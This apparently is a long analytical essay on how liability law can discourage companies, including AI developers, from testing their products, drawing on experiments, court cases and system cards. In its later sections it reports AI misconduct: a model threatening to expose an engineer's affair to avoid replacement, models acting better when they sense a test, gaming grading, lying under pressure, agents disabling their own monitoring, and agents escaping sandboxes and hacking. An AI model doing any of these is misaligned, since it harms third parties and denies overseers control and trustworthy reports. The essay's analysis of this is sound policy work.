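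Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger that the company might learn it belongs in the expensive group "classification risk". It should matter less to a very large developer, which can absorb a bad result, than to a small firm selling a specialized chatbot. If repairs work well, it hardly matters to anyone. With the original figures, a company that looked would pay either 1 or 11 in total, and even a very cautious one would probably prefer that to paying 10 for certain.

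Insurers could also remove the reason to prefer ignorance. In one policy that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe, everybody pays the same premium, and the insurer gives a rebate to customers who investigate, discover that their activity is dangerous and pay for the extra precautions. In the example, a company that investigated could then pay 9 whatever it found. This works only if the insurer can verify that the company investigated and took the precautions.

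### Why the incentive may be stronger for AI developers

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive not to investigate exists wherever people sue over dangerous products, but may be especially strong in AI. Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods have regulators who can demand information or order recalls, so a company that tests nothing still risks trouble with the government. Ramakrishnan overstates the contrast slightly by writing that AI development has no such regulator, since the same article cites laws in California and New York that require large developers to adopt safety protocols. But the provisions it cites concern catastrophic behavior by AI systems, so they would do little about a wrong answer on two prescription drugs.

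He also points out that AI companies employ most of the people who understand these systems. Independent testing groups often depend on the companies for access, and many of their staff used to work for the companies and may still own shares in them. An injured user may therefore struggle to find an expert who is able and willing to testify against a developer. This lowers h in the calculation, and the drop is largest when the company has produced no research for an outside expert to use.

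This shortage of outside expertise also makes the incentive more harmful. A university laboratory can buy crayons and test them for toxic metals if the manufacturer doesn't, but nobody outside an AI developer can examine the internals of a private model without the developer's permission. Ramakrishnan suggests that getting better information about the risks of advanced AI may be the most urgent task in governing it, and he finds it disturbing that injury law discourages companies from collecting that information.

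### Whether strict liability would cure the problem

One reason Ramakrishnan calls strict liability only a partial cure is that punitive damages would survive it. But punitive damages alone would make ignorance cheaper only if repairs are poor. Suppose compensation is 100 whatever the company knew, and juries double the amount if it knew. Looking then costs 4 and not looking costs 10, but ignorance becomes cheaper once a repair leaves more than 40% of the risk. That could easily happen with language models, because training can change what a model reports without improving what it does, as Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning did.

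His objection about evidence is more serious. He argues that strict liability makes it even more costly for a company to produce evidence that its product causes harm, because that evidence may be all a victim needs. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's internal parameters so that anyone can run it. If criminals use the published model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was responsible. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, they might have been able to prove this from its logs. Both liability rules therefore reward the riskier kind of release, but under negligence the developer must also worry that a jury will find the release careless.

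The calculation supports him only modestly. If courts applying negligence law always fault a company that didn't look and never fault one that looked and made the repair, looking costs 2 instead of 3. Looking is then cheaper than not looking whenever victims have more than a 10% chance of winning without the company's research, instead of 15%. But if their chance is 5%, as in the example based on Wagner's argument, not looking is cheaper under both rules.

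The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. Weil argues that negligence depends on whether a company left out some reasonable precaution, and that some AI failures come from behavior that current science can't predict or prevent. In those cases a court can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken, so the developer pays nothing, whereas under strict liability it would still have to pay.

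Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be careless, even if nobody knew how to make it safer. He found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict, a defense he thinks would invite punitive damages. The developers he studied said they had taken reasonable precautions.

This reply shows that negligence law can reach more cases than Weil allows. But strict liability probably still has an advantage where a good test doesn't yet exist. A jury can blame the chatbot company for not asking neutral questions, which any developer can do, but not easily for failing to use a probe that nobody has invented. A company that must pay for every injury has a reason to invent one, at least if victims can prove what injured them.

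*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) mentions other common arguments for stricter liability. Economic studies tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially as AI systems act more independently and developers know much more than the businesses using them. Writers also recommend strict liability because it is predictable and reduces litigation.

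But less litigation can also mean less information. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness will look for internal emails, skipped tests and ignored warnings, and what she finds may reach regulators and the public. Under strict liability she has less reason to search. Joshua Teitelbaum and colleagues, in research on previously unimagined risks, add that negligence rulings spread awareness of a newly discovered danger because courts spell out what careful companies must now do. Ramakrishnan also expects a negligence rule to strengthen the position of a company's own lawyers, because they can tell executives that thorough testing will help in court. They can't make that argument if the company has to pay regardless.

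Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot did something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, that behavior alone would allow a jury to find the developer negligent. This should raise the cost of not investigating while still letting a careful developer defend itself. It wouldn't help victims who can't show that the chatbot caused their injury, and he doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough without regulation that requires developers to investigate.

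### Commercial reasons to look

A company may also look because customers want a reliable product. With U at zero, looking costs 3, so it is worth doing if it adds more than 3 in profit. Suppose the whole benefit came from advertising clean results, and the company expects a clean result four times out of five. Each clean result would then have to be worth more than 3.75. A contract with a hospital network could easily be worth that much, and the network's staff could ask to see the tests before choosing a chatbot.

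Ordinary users put less pressure on the company. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists market forces, liability law and regulation as the usual incentives for making products safe, and warns that market forces may be weak in AI because consumers know little about how safe the systems are. Consumers could wait to see which products fail, but some would get hurt in the meantime.

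Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage testing. Ramakrishnan cites a survey of earlier research that found companies are often deterred more by the damage a lawsuit does to their reputation than by the money they might lose. That should encourage a company to test if it thinks it will otherwise end up in court. But testing can also produce an internal report that damages the company's reputation if it leaks.

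A company's strongest commercial reason to compare its chatbot's answers with the chatbot's beliefs may be that this is an inexpensive way to find mistakes, which the company may be able to correct without collecting new medical data. This benefit exists under any liability rule, though it is smallest when nobody knows how to remove the contradiction.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that looking always finds the flaw. Suppose instead that U is 40, the test finds only half of all flaws, and the company pays for the ones it misses as if it had not looked. Looking then costs 4, the same as not looking. Under strict liability, with U at 100, even a test that found only 13% of flaws would barely be worth its cost. Weak tests are therefore much easier to justify when ignorance is expensive. False alarms would add to the cost of looking.

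It also assumes that the company can pay. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a catastrophe would cost $200 billion and the developer has $5 billion. Spending an extra $150 million on safety would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, which prevents $800 million in harm on average. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so under strict liability the spending would reduce its expected losses by only $20 million, and it won't make the investment. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would work somewhat better, because the extra precautions might persuade a jury that the developer isn't liable. The problem mainly concerns the worst harms advanced AI might cause, since a developer can usually pay a single hospital bill.

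The company could also instruct its chatbot to refuse all questions about drug combinations, which would protect it from lawsuits without its learning what the model believes. Henderson and colleagues describe a similar danger in defamation law. If developers can't predict what an AI will say about people, liability may lead them to build systems that say only nice things about people, or nothing at all, and so conceal true and useful information. For the user with two prescriptions, a refusal is better than a false reassurance but worse than the correct answer the model could have given her.

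Whether a company runs an honesty evaluation also depends on who makes the decision. The manager who orders one may have to explain a late release next month, while any savings from avoided lawsuits will appear years later in somebody else's budget. That manager could decide against the evaluation even if it would be expected to save the company money. An engineer who is worried about patients could run it anyway, even if the company would be expected to lose money as a result.

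## Do people and companies in fact avoid learning so as to avoid blame?

The previous section calculated when a company would gain by not looking. Experiments give fairly clean evidence that many people do choose not to look when they gain by it, although only a few dollars were at stake. The evidence about companies is messier, because a firm that skips a test may be afraid of a lawsuit, worried about bad press, short of money or just not interested.

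### Choosing ignorance in the laboratory

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one person in each pair choose between option A, which paid the chooser $6, and option B, which paid the chooser $5. In the first version, choosers could see that the other person, a stranger, would get $1 under A and $5 under B. Choosing B cost them $1 and raised the stranger's pay by $4, and 74% chose it.

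In the second version, a coin toss had determined whether the other person's payments were the same as before or swapped between the two options. If they were swapped, A was best for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% never did. Among choosers whose interests conflicted with the other person's, 37% picked the generous option, half the rate in the first version.

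Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the other person's payments and one that didn't, so that knowing took no more effort than not knowing. They also arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Generous choices fell from 78% to 22%. More than half of the choosers opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and all of them took the $6. Laziness can't explain the result, though the percentages are rough because only 27 of the 54 students were choosers.

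In *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined experiments like these, with 6,531 participants, and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it. Shaul Shalvi, a coauthor, told IFLScience (*40 percent of people willingly choose ignorance*) that people who chose to learn were about 7 points more altruistic than people who got the information automatically. So generous people are more likely to seek the information, and the behavior of those who seek it is a poor guide to how the others would have behaved had they known.

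*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies and found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%. More did so under time pressure or when learning was expensive. Far fewer did so when they would get the information unless they acted to avoid it. Some participants probably stayed ignorant only because they weren't paying attention.

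*Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2013) came closest to testing a knowledge-based rule. A third party could punish the chooser after seeing the decision and its result. For the same unfair result, third parties punished choosers who had stayed ignorant less than those who had known. But they also punished choosers for staying ignorant when nobody had lost out, so ignorance was only a partial excuse.

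In Larson and Capra's version, nobody could identify or punish the participants, so they seem to have been protecting their opinion of themselves. If managers do the same, a knowledge-based rule adds to a reluctance to learn that they already have, and repealing the rule would not remove that reluctance.

### AI models with the same choice

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) gave four AI models a similar choice. Each model played a professional about to launch a system, for instance in healthcare or fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and canceling earned nothing. The model could inspect safety evidence before deciding, or launch without looking at it.

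Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 68%, and OpenAI's o3 in 48%. The seriousness of the possible problem affected these rates most. For o3, the rate rose from 15% when the problem would be negligible to 89% when it would be severe. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points.

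Tafveez then used 50 scenarios to separate the price of looking from what a model would have to do once it knew.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking is free and creates no duties | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking costs 60 points and creates no duties | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Looking is free, but the model must fix any problem, which could delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

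When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the threat of cancellation, o3's inspection rate recovered to 86% and Sonnet 4.6's to 96%. Tafveez concluded that the models mostly avoid evidence because they must give up points to get it or because it threatens their payoff, and seldom because knowing would oblige them to act. When models lost 60 points for looking, a duty to fix problems raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to about 50% and Opus 4.8's from 72% to over 90%, perhaps because the wording made inspection sound like standard procedure.

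In the simplest case, with free information and nobody to punish them, about half of Larson and Capra's human choosers preferred not to know, while every model looked every time. But the models' behavior is not reassuring about companies, because knowing threatens a company's payoff under a knowledge-based rule, and o3 looked much less often when it faced such a threat.

None of the models' explanations for skipping mentioned a preference for not knowing. This is weak evidence about motive, because models' explanations can omit the real reasons for their decisions, and Tafveez's coding rules favored the label for cost-benefit reasoning. The prompts also stated every price and probability, so the study didn't test whether a model would detect missing information unprompted.

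### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner's 1997 article on toxic products contains the best-known figure about companies. No toxicity research, she wrote, was available for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce. The figure comes from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. The council estimated these shares from samples:

| Kind of chemical | Share with no toxicity information |
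|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Other chemicals, amount unknown | 82% |

Wagner's figure refers to the last three rows, which cover about 48,500 chemicals and average 79%.

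Cost, the most obvious innocent reason for not testing chemicals, does not seem to have been the main one. By 1996, testing whether one chemical could cause cancer cost $2 million to $4 million, although basic screening was much cheaper. But manufacturers tested the chemicals they sold in large quantities no more often than others, even though they could spread the expense over more sales. Wagner also looked at 43 little-studied chemicals and found that there were typically between ten and a thousand times as many patents mentioning a chemical as toxicity studies of it. Companies were spending money on new uses for these chemicals, so they could probably have afforded some safety research.

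It is harder to rule out that companies skip safety tests out of indifference. Wagner herself points out that customers tend to assume products are safe and don't reward testing, and that competitors can use one firm's results for free. She cites a study of nine companies in which product design was so divided up that officials could wrongly assume someone else had checked the product's safety. A firm like that would have skipped the tests even if nobody could sue it.

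Manufacturers may also have done some of the missing research and kept the results to themselves, as Wagner accepts. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), she argues that companies often know more than the public about the harm they cause and sometimes conceal it. The 1984 figures therefore don't show whether a company never tested a chemical or tested it and withheld the results.

So the chemical data fit the theory that liability discourages testing, but they fit other theories about as well. Comparing testing before and after a change in liability law would provide much stronger evidence.

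Public information improved somewhat after Wagner wrote. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. It found no public data on basic toxicity for 43% of them, and a full set for only 7%. The 43% is not directly comparable with the 78% in the table, because the two studies counted different things. In 2004 Wagner still considered the gaps severe, and she had come to blame regulators more, because they were more likely to respond to a company's bad news with fines and restrictions than with a reward. Since then, the European Union and Congress have strengthened regulators' powers to demand data, as a later section explains.

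### Engineers who don't read patents

A federal statute lets courts triple the damages a patent infringer owes. In *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), the Supreme Court reserved these larger awards for egregious conduct, judged by what the infringer knew when it acted. An engineer who reads a competitor's patent and then builds something similar may therefore cost her employer far more than a colleague who builds the same thing without having read it.

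Some companies have admitted to avoiding knowledge that could increase their liability. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in *To Promote Innovation* (2003) that some participants in its hearings on the patent system did not read their competitors' patents for fear of triple damages. The law professor Mark Lemley wrote in *Ignoring Patents* (2008) that lawyers in the computer industry and others like it commonly tell engineers not to read patents.

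Lemley also gave a reason that has little to do with damages. A complex product may touch on thousands of patents, many of them vague, and most of their owners never sue, so most companies couldn't justify the time and money needed to check them all. That explains why a company doesn't pay for a search, but not why it would forbid an engineer to spend ten minutes reading a patent she is curious about. Such a ban does almost nothing except reduce the company's legal exposure. Avoiding bad publicity is an unlikely motive too, since the press rarely covers engineers reading patents.

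Patents are therefore the clearest example of companies avoiding knowledge because the law penalizes them for having it. It is less clear how many engineers obey instructions not to read patents. When Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed nanotechnology researchers for *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012), many said they read patents and learned something technical from them.

A general ban on reading patents is also safer for a company than hiding from its attorney that it had copied a design, as Pentalpha did in *Global-Tech*. A company that avoids all patents usually has no suspicions about a particular one, so it is hard to call it willfully blind. In 2011 Congress barred patent owners from using a company's failure to get legal advice about a patent as proof that it infringed willfully, which made it even safer not to ask a lawyer.

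### Investigations without reports

A company hit by a cyberattack can hardly avoid investigating, since it needs to get the intruders out, but it can avoid writing down what went wrong. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), interviewed more than 60 people who deal with such attacks, including lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators.

They found that lawyers commonly take charge of the response to keep the findings out of court under attorney-client privilege or a related protection for material prepared for lawsuits. The lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defenses, and they limited which of the client's staff could see the conclusions. Increasingly, they told investigators not to write a final report. One reason for their caution was a 2020 ruling that ordered the bank Capital One to hand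 over an outside firm's report on its data breach.

The motive is unusually clear here because the people who gave the instructions stated the purpose. Cost is a poor explanation, since the client has already paid for the investigation and a summary adds little to the bill. Fear of publicity is harder to rule out, because a report that comes out in court can also reach the press. Interviews can show that a practice exists more easily than they can show how common it is.

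This practice also harms the company itself. Its executives may know that an attacker got in, while its engineers never receive the list of weaknesses they need to keep out the next one. In the drug example, this would be like telling the medical chatbot company's lawyers, but not the people who train the model, about the false reassurance.

Courts have found the same kind of behavior at Google. For years its internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed a setting. Companies have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but Google left its employees to decide which chats to keep. In 2023 Judge James Donato, hearing an antitrust case about Google's app store, found that Google had intended to undermine the discovery process. In the government's case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by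 how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no penalty for this, because a penalty would not have changed his decision that Google had broken the law.

Disappearing chats can have ordinary purposes, such as letting colleagues talk freely, but Donato's finding about intent makes it hard to believe that Google had no other purpose. Google's employees knew what they had written to each other, however, so the case is evidence that companies avoid keeping records, and we can learn little from it about whether they avoid knowledge. It also concerned competition law, under which a company's candid remarks about its rivals can be very damaging.

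Lawyers give milder forms of this advice all the time. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) cites an article for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". The article warns that an employee who writes "this is negligence", even in private notes, may be giving the other side damning evidence. The Chamber, a business federation, cites the article to show that such advice is routine and proper. Much of it is proper, since an engineer's guess can look like the company's conclusion when a lawyer reads it to a jury. But if the advice is routine, many employees must have learned to hesitate before writing down a suspicion.

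### Meta's research on young users

Meta employs researchers to study the people who use Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked some of their findings about teenagers, and many lawsuits followed. In one lawsuit, the District of Columbia obtained four documents from late 2022 and 2023 in which Meta's researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them.

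The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth concerned a presentation researchers had planned to give executives about harmful content teenagers were seeing.

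Meta argued that the documents were privileged, but in October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams disagreed. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*) and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

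Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and disagreed with Williams. The federal judge relied partly on sworn statements from Meta employees (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose brief supports Meta, that judge found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. In July 2026 the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's order. It found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), but that finding does not mean the order was right.

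The other California ruling, from a state court in Los Angeles, is the most relevant to deliberate ignorance. It held that lawyers may give a client confidential advice about what research to do in the future, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The other side may tell the jury that a study was never done, but it may not see the advice that led the company to drop it. Under this ruling, a company whose lawyers talk it out of a study has no findings to destroy, and outsiders will seldom learn why the study wasn't done.

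According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta ran a study in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. School districts suing Meta allege that it then abandoned the research and did not publish the results. Meta replied that it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better, so the objection has some merit, but Meta could also have run a better study.

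The trials of 2026 went badly for Meta but did not answer this question, because none of the outcomes required a finding about why Meta had dropped or rewritten any particular piece of research. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, one day after a verdict in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to resolve claims by 47 states, as PBS News reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement ended a federal trial in California before a verdict.

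The four documents are still strong evidence of motive, because they connect particular research to the fear of particular lawsuits. Few companies leave such a clear record. But four documents can't show how often this happened at a company with a large research staff, or whether it prevented any studies. Meta certainly had other motives too. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified in August that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*. Meta had also learned from Haugen's leak how much press coverage of its own research could damage it, with or without a lawsuit.

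### Companies that looked anyway

Meta had findings to leak because it had paid for the research. It presumably thought that understanding its users was worth the risk.

The effect of approval rules shows up in the chemical data. American law requires extensive safety tests before a company can sell a new drug, pesticide or food additive, and those three groups had the smallest share of untested chemicals. The rules don't explain everything, because cosmetic ingredients faced no comparable requirement and were still more likely than industrial chemicals to have some toxicity data. Even among drugs and their ingredients, the council found no toxicity data for one in four.

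Companies have also agreed to supply data under regulatory pressure. After its 1998 study, the EPA asked manufacturers to volunteer basic safety information on their high-volume chemicals and warned that it might otherwise order tests. Companies agreed to provide the information for more than 2,200 chemicals. They still faced the liability rules that Wagner had blamed for discouraging research, so those rules can't have been an insurmountable obstacle. But much of what companies submitted was research they already had, which supports the suspicion that they had sometimes withheld what they knew rather than avoided learning it.

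Monsanto, the chemical manufacturer, may have investigated the safety of its products without any such pressure. Two accounts from the early 1980s, which Wagner cites, describe it as taking long-term safety very seriously, and its chief executive said at the time that regulators had no relevance to the need for its testing programs. Wagner is not convinced, because although Monsanto reviewed the scientific literature on its chemicals, she found it unclear whether it ran its own tests where the literature had gaps. About a decade later, the EPA proposed two basic screening tests for several chemicals, at an estimated $200,000 to $328,000 each, and Monsanto objected that the cost would be burdensome.

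## Are AI developers looking less because of legal risk?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer dropping an honesty evaluation or an interpretability project because of legal risk. The leading developers test their models for dishonesty and publish some of the results, including embarrassing ones. This is only modest reassurance, because a company that canceled a test for legal reasons would be unlikely to announce it. Many of the lawsuits that might discourage testing also date only from 2025 and 2026.

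### What developers publish

Developers usually publish a report on each major new model, called a system card or model card. The 2025 reports below cover models that developers have since replaced, but the reports show what each company was willing to look for and make public.

Anthropic has gone furthest in looking inside its models. For its system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behavior had depended on noticing the test. Only a developer with access to the model's internals could have found this, and the finding casts doubt on Anthropic's own safety tests. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4 described an invented scenario in which the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair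 to avoid being replaced.

OpenAI has relied more on the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. Its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoned responses to a sample of realistic conversations, compared with 4.8% for the older model o3. Because the product has hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI was in effect publicly admitting to a great many deceptive answers, even at the lower rate. But a percentage doesn't identify any particular falsehood, so it gave OpenAI the kind of general knowledge that courts have often found insufficient for liability.

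Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon disclosed the accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning. It also described tests that tempted Argon to sabotage safety monitoring. Argon did not, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has published less. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and added a short model card about six weeks later. Yet that card contained a plainer honesty score than most of its competitors have offered. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the examples in MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones. In November 2025 xAI reported 49% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, just inside the company's own limit of 50%.

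Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed misconduct by their models outside these reports. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) lists two such disclosures among its related stories. Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations on their own during tests, and OpenAI said its agents had disabled their own monitoring.

So none of these four companies has acted as if learning nothing were its safest course. But each company chooses which tests to report, and much of this disclosure is voluntary. Anthropic describes its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, as an account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. A company can also publish a model's overall rate of deception while avoiding the narrower tests, such as one on drug combinations, that would give it specific knowledge.

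### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's estate accuses OpenAI of testing too little. According to the complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of the model GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by one day. The estate alleges that this "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week" and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Other plaintiffs have made similar claims, and one adds that Microsoft approved the release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

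OpenAI's answer relies on the same testing, which it says included "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health".

Both sides therefore treat testing as a sign of care, as they should in a negligence case. OpenAI allegedly shortened its testing because it was racing Google, and that decision became a central part of the case against it. After *Raine*, a developer's lawyer would have good reason to recommend more testing before a launch.

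The same lawyer might recommend fewer written objections. The estate's account is damaging because OpenAI's safety staff allegedly asked for more time, which suggests the company knew it was taking a risk. If they had not asked, the estate could still call a week of testing careless, but it would have a weaker case for punitive damages.

Skipping a test may also help a developer by leaving everyone unsure what the test would have found. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the company was careless, that its product injured her, and that she would not have been injured if the company had been careful. Gabriel Weil argues that people who sue AI developers will often lose on the last point, because models are so opaque that nobody can say whether another month of testing would have prevented the harm.

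Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when they have strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan calls this version of the rule especially friendly to plaintiffs but finds weaker versions throughout negligence law.

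The problem should be smaller for a missing honesty evaluation than for a missing month of general testing. If the medical chatbot company still has the model, the injured user's expert can ask it the neutral questions the company never asked and check whether its answers contradict those the user received. It is much harder to reconstruct what red teamers would have thought to try in May 2024.

### What Anthropic has told investors

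A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

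Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company adds that its ability to measure how well their aims match its own "may decline as a result". It also says that its models increasingly perform its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic could therefore come to know less about its models for reasons unrelated to legal risk, and a developer in this position might be misled even if it ran every honesty evaluation it could think of.

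The filing also shows that some laws reward candor. If an S-1 leaves out an important fact, the company can be liable for investors' losses even if the omission was an honest mistake, so ignorance is a poor defense. Companies respond by warning about almost everything. They also have to distinguish possible problems from ones they already know about. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to pursue a claim that Google's parent company had described security problems as merely possible when it already knew of one. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by ABC News, covers both cases by saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

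Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, but it does much less for a chatbot user who takes two prescription drugs. A company can satisfy it with a general warning that safeguards are incomplete, without finding out whether its chatbot misstates a particular drug interaction. Such a disclosure can be candid about the problem and still not help a patient avoid it.

### A lawsuit built from public statements

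Anthropic filed an amended S-1 on November 10, 2026. Two days later, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) quoted it in their lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, titled *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. The groups want a California court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026).

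The nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe involving AI could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Investors may read that as a reason to pay less for the shares, but the nonprofits present it as an admission that the company is creating a danger nobody can pay for. They also quote statements by executives going back more than a decade, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go very badly.

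The rest of the complaint's opening mostly describes incidents. The groups allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The complaint also describes AI agents trying to hack a university's digital library, entering an Australian government health database, sending a false report to the Philadelphia police, and getting past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

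These incidents are a poor test of whether ignorance protects a developer, because most affected outsiders who could notice. The Philadelphia police would have had the false tip even if Anthropic hadn't investigated it. But when a chatbot gives a patient an answer that it would contradict under neutral questioning, the patient doesn't see the contradiction, and perhaps nobody will unless the developer looks for it. A company could therefore become more open about incidents, because it can't hide them for long, while remaining reluctant to run honesty evaluations.

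The groups also treat ignorance as part of the wrong. They call the companies' systems "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand" and argue that companies can't protect the public from systems whose inner workings they don't understand. By this argument, a developer that does no interpretability research would be in a worse position than one that does a lot. California's unfair competition law doesn't generally require proof that a business meant to do wrong, so a company has less room to defend itself by saying it didn't know. But no court has accepted the argument yet, and an order to stop developing new models would be an extraordinary remedy.

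Developers' promises to be careful can also lead to lawsuits. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit in which AI users in two states allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke competition law by publicly pledging to slow their work on AI. A company that read both complaints might conclude that it is safest to say very little publicly about risk.

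### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from a company without suing it first. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

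The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It can show that a claim was deceptive without proving that the company knew the claim was false, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. So if the medical chatbot company advertised honest answers without ever testing for honesty, its lack of evidence would count against it. A failed honesty evaluation in its files would count against it more, because investigators could compare the result with the advertisement.

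The subpoenas may therefore encourage developers to test before making claims, and to make them vaguer. They also make it riskier to write internal reports on incidents, since staff now know that the government may read them. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

### Does candor raise a developer's exposure?

In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that candor is "good for safety but terrible for litigation". They point out that product liability often depends on whether a danger was foreseeable, and that punitive damages depend on whether a company knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. The companies that warn most honestly therefore produce the most evidence against themselves. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' chief lawyers to "push hard to tone down the candor", and call this the rational legal move.

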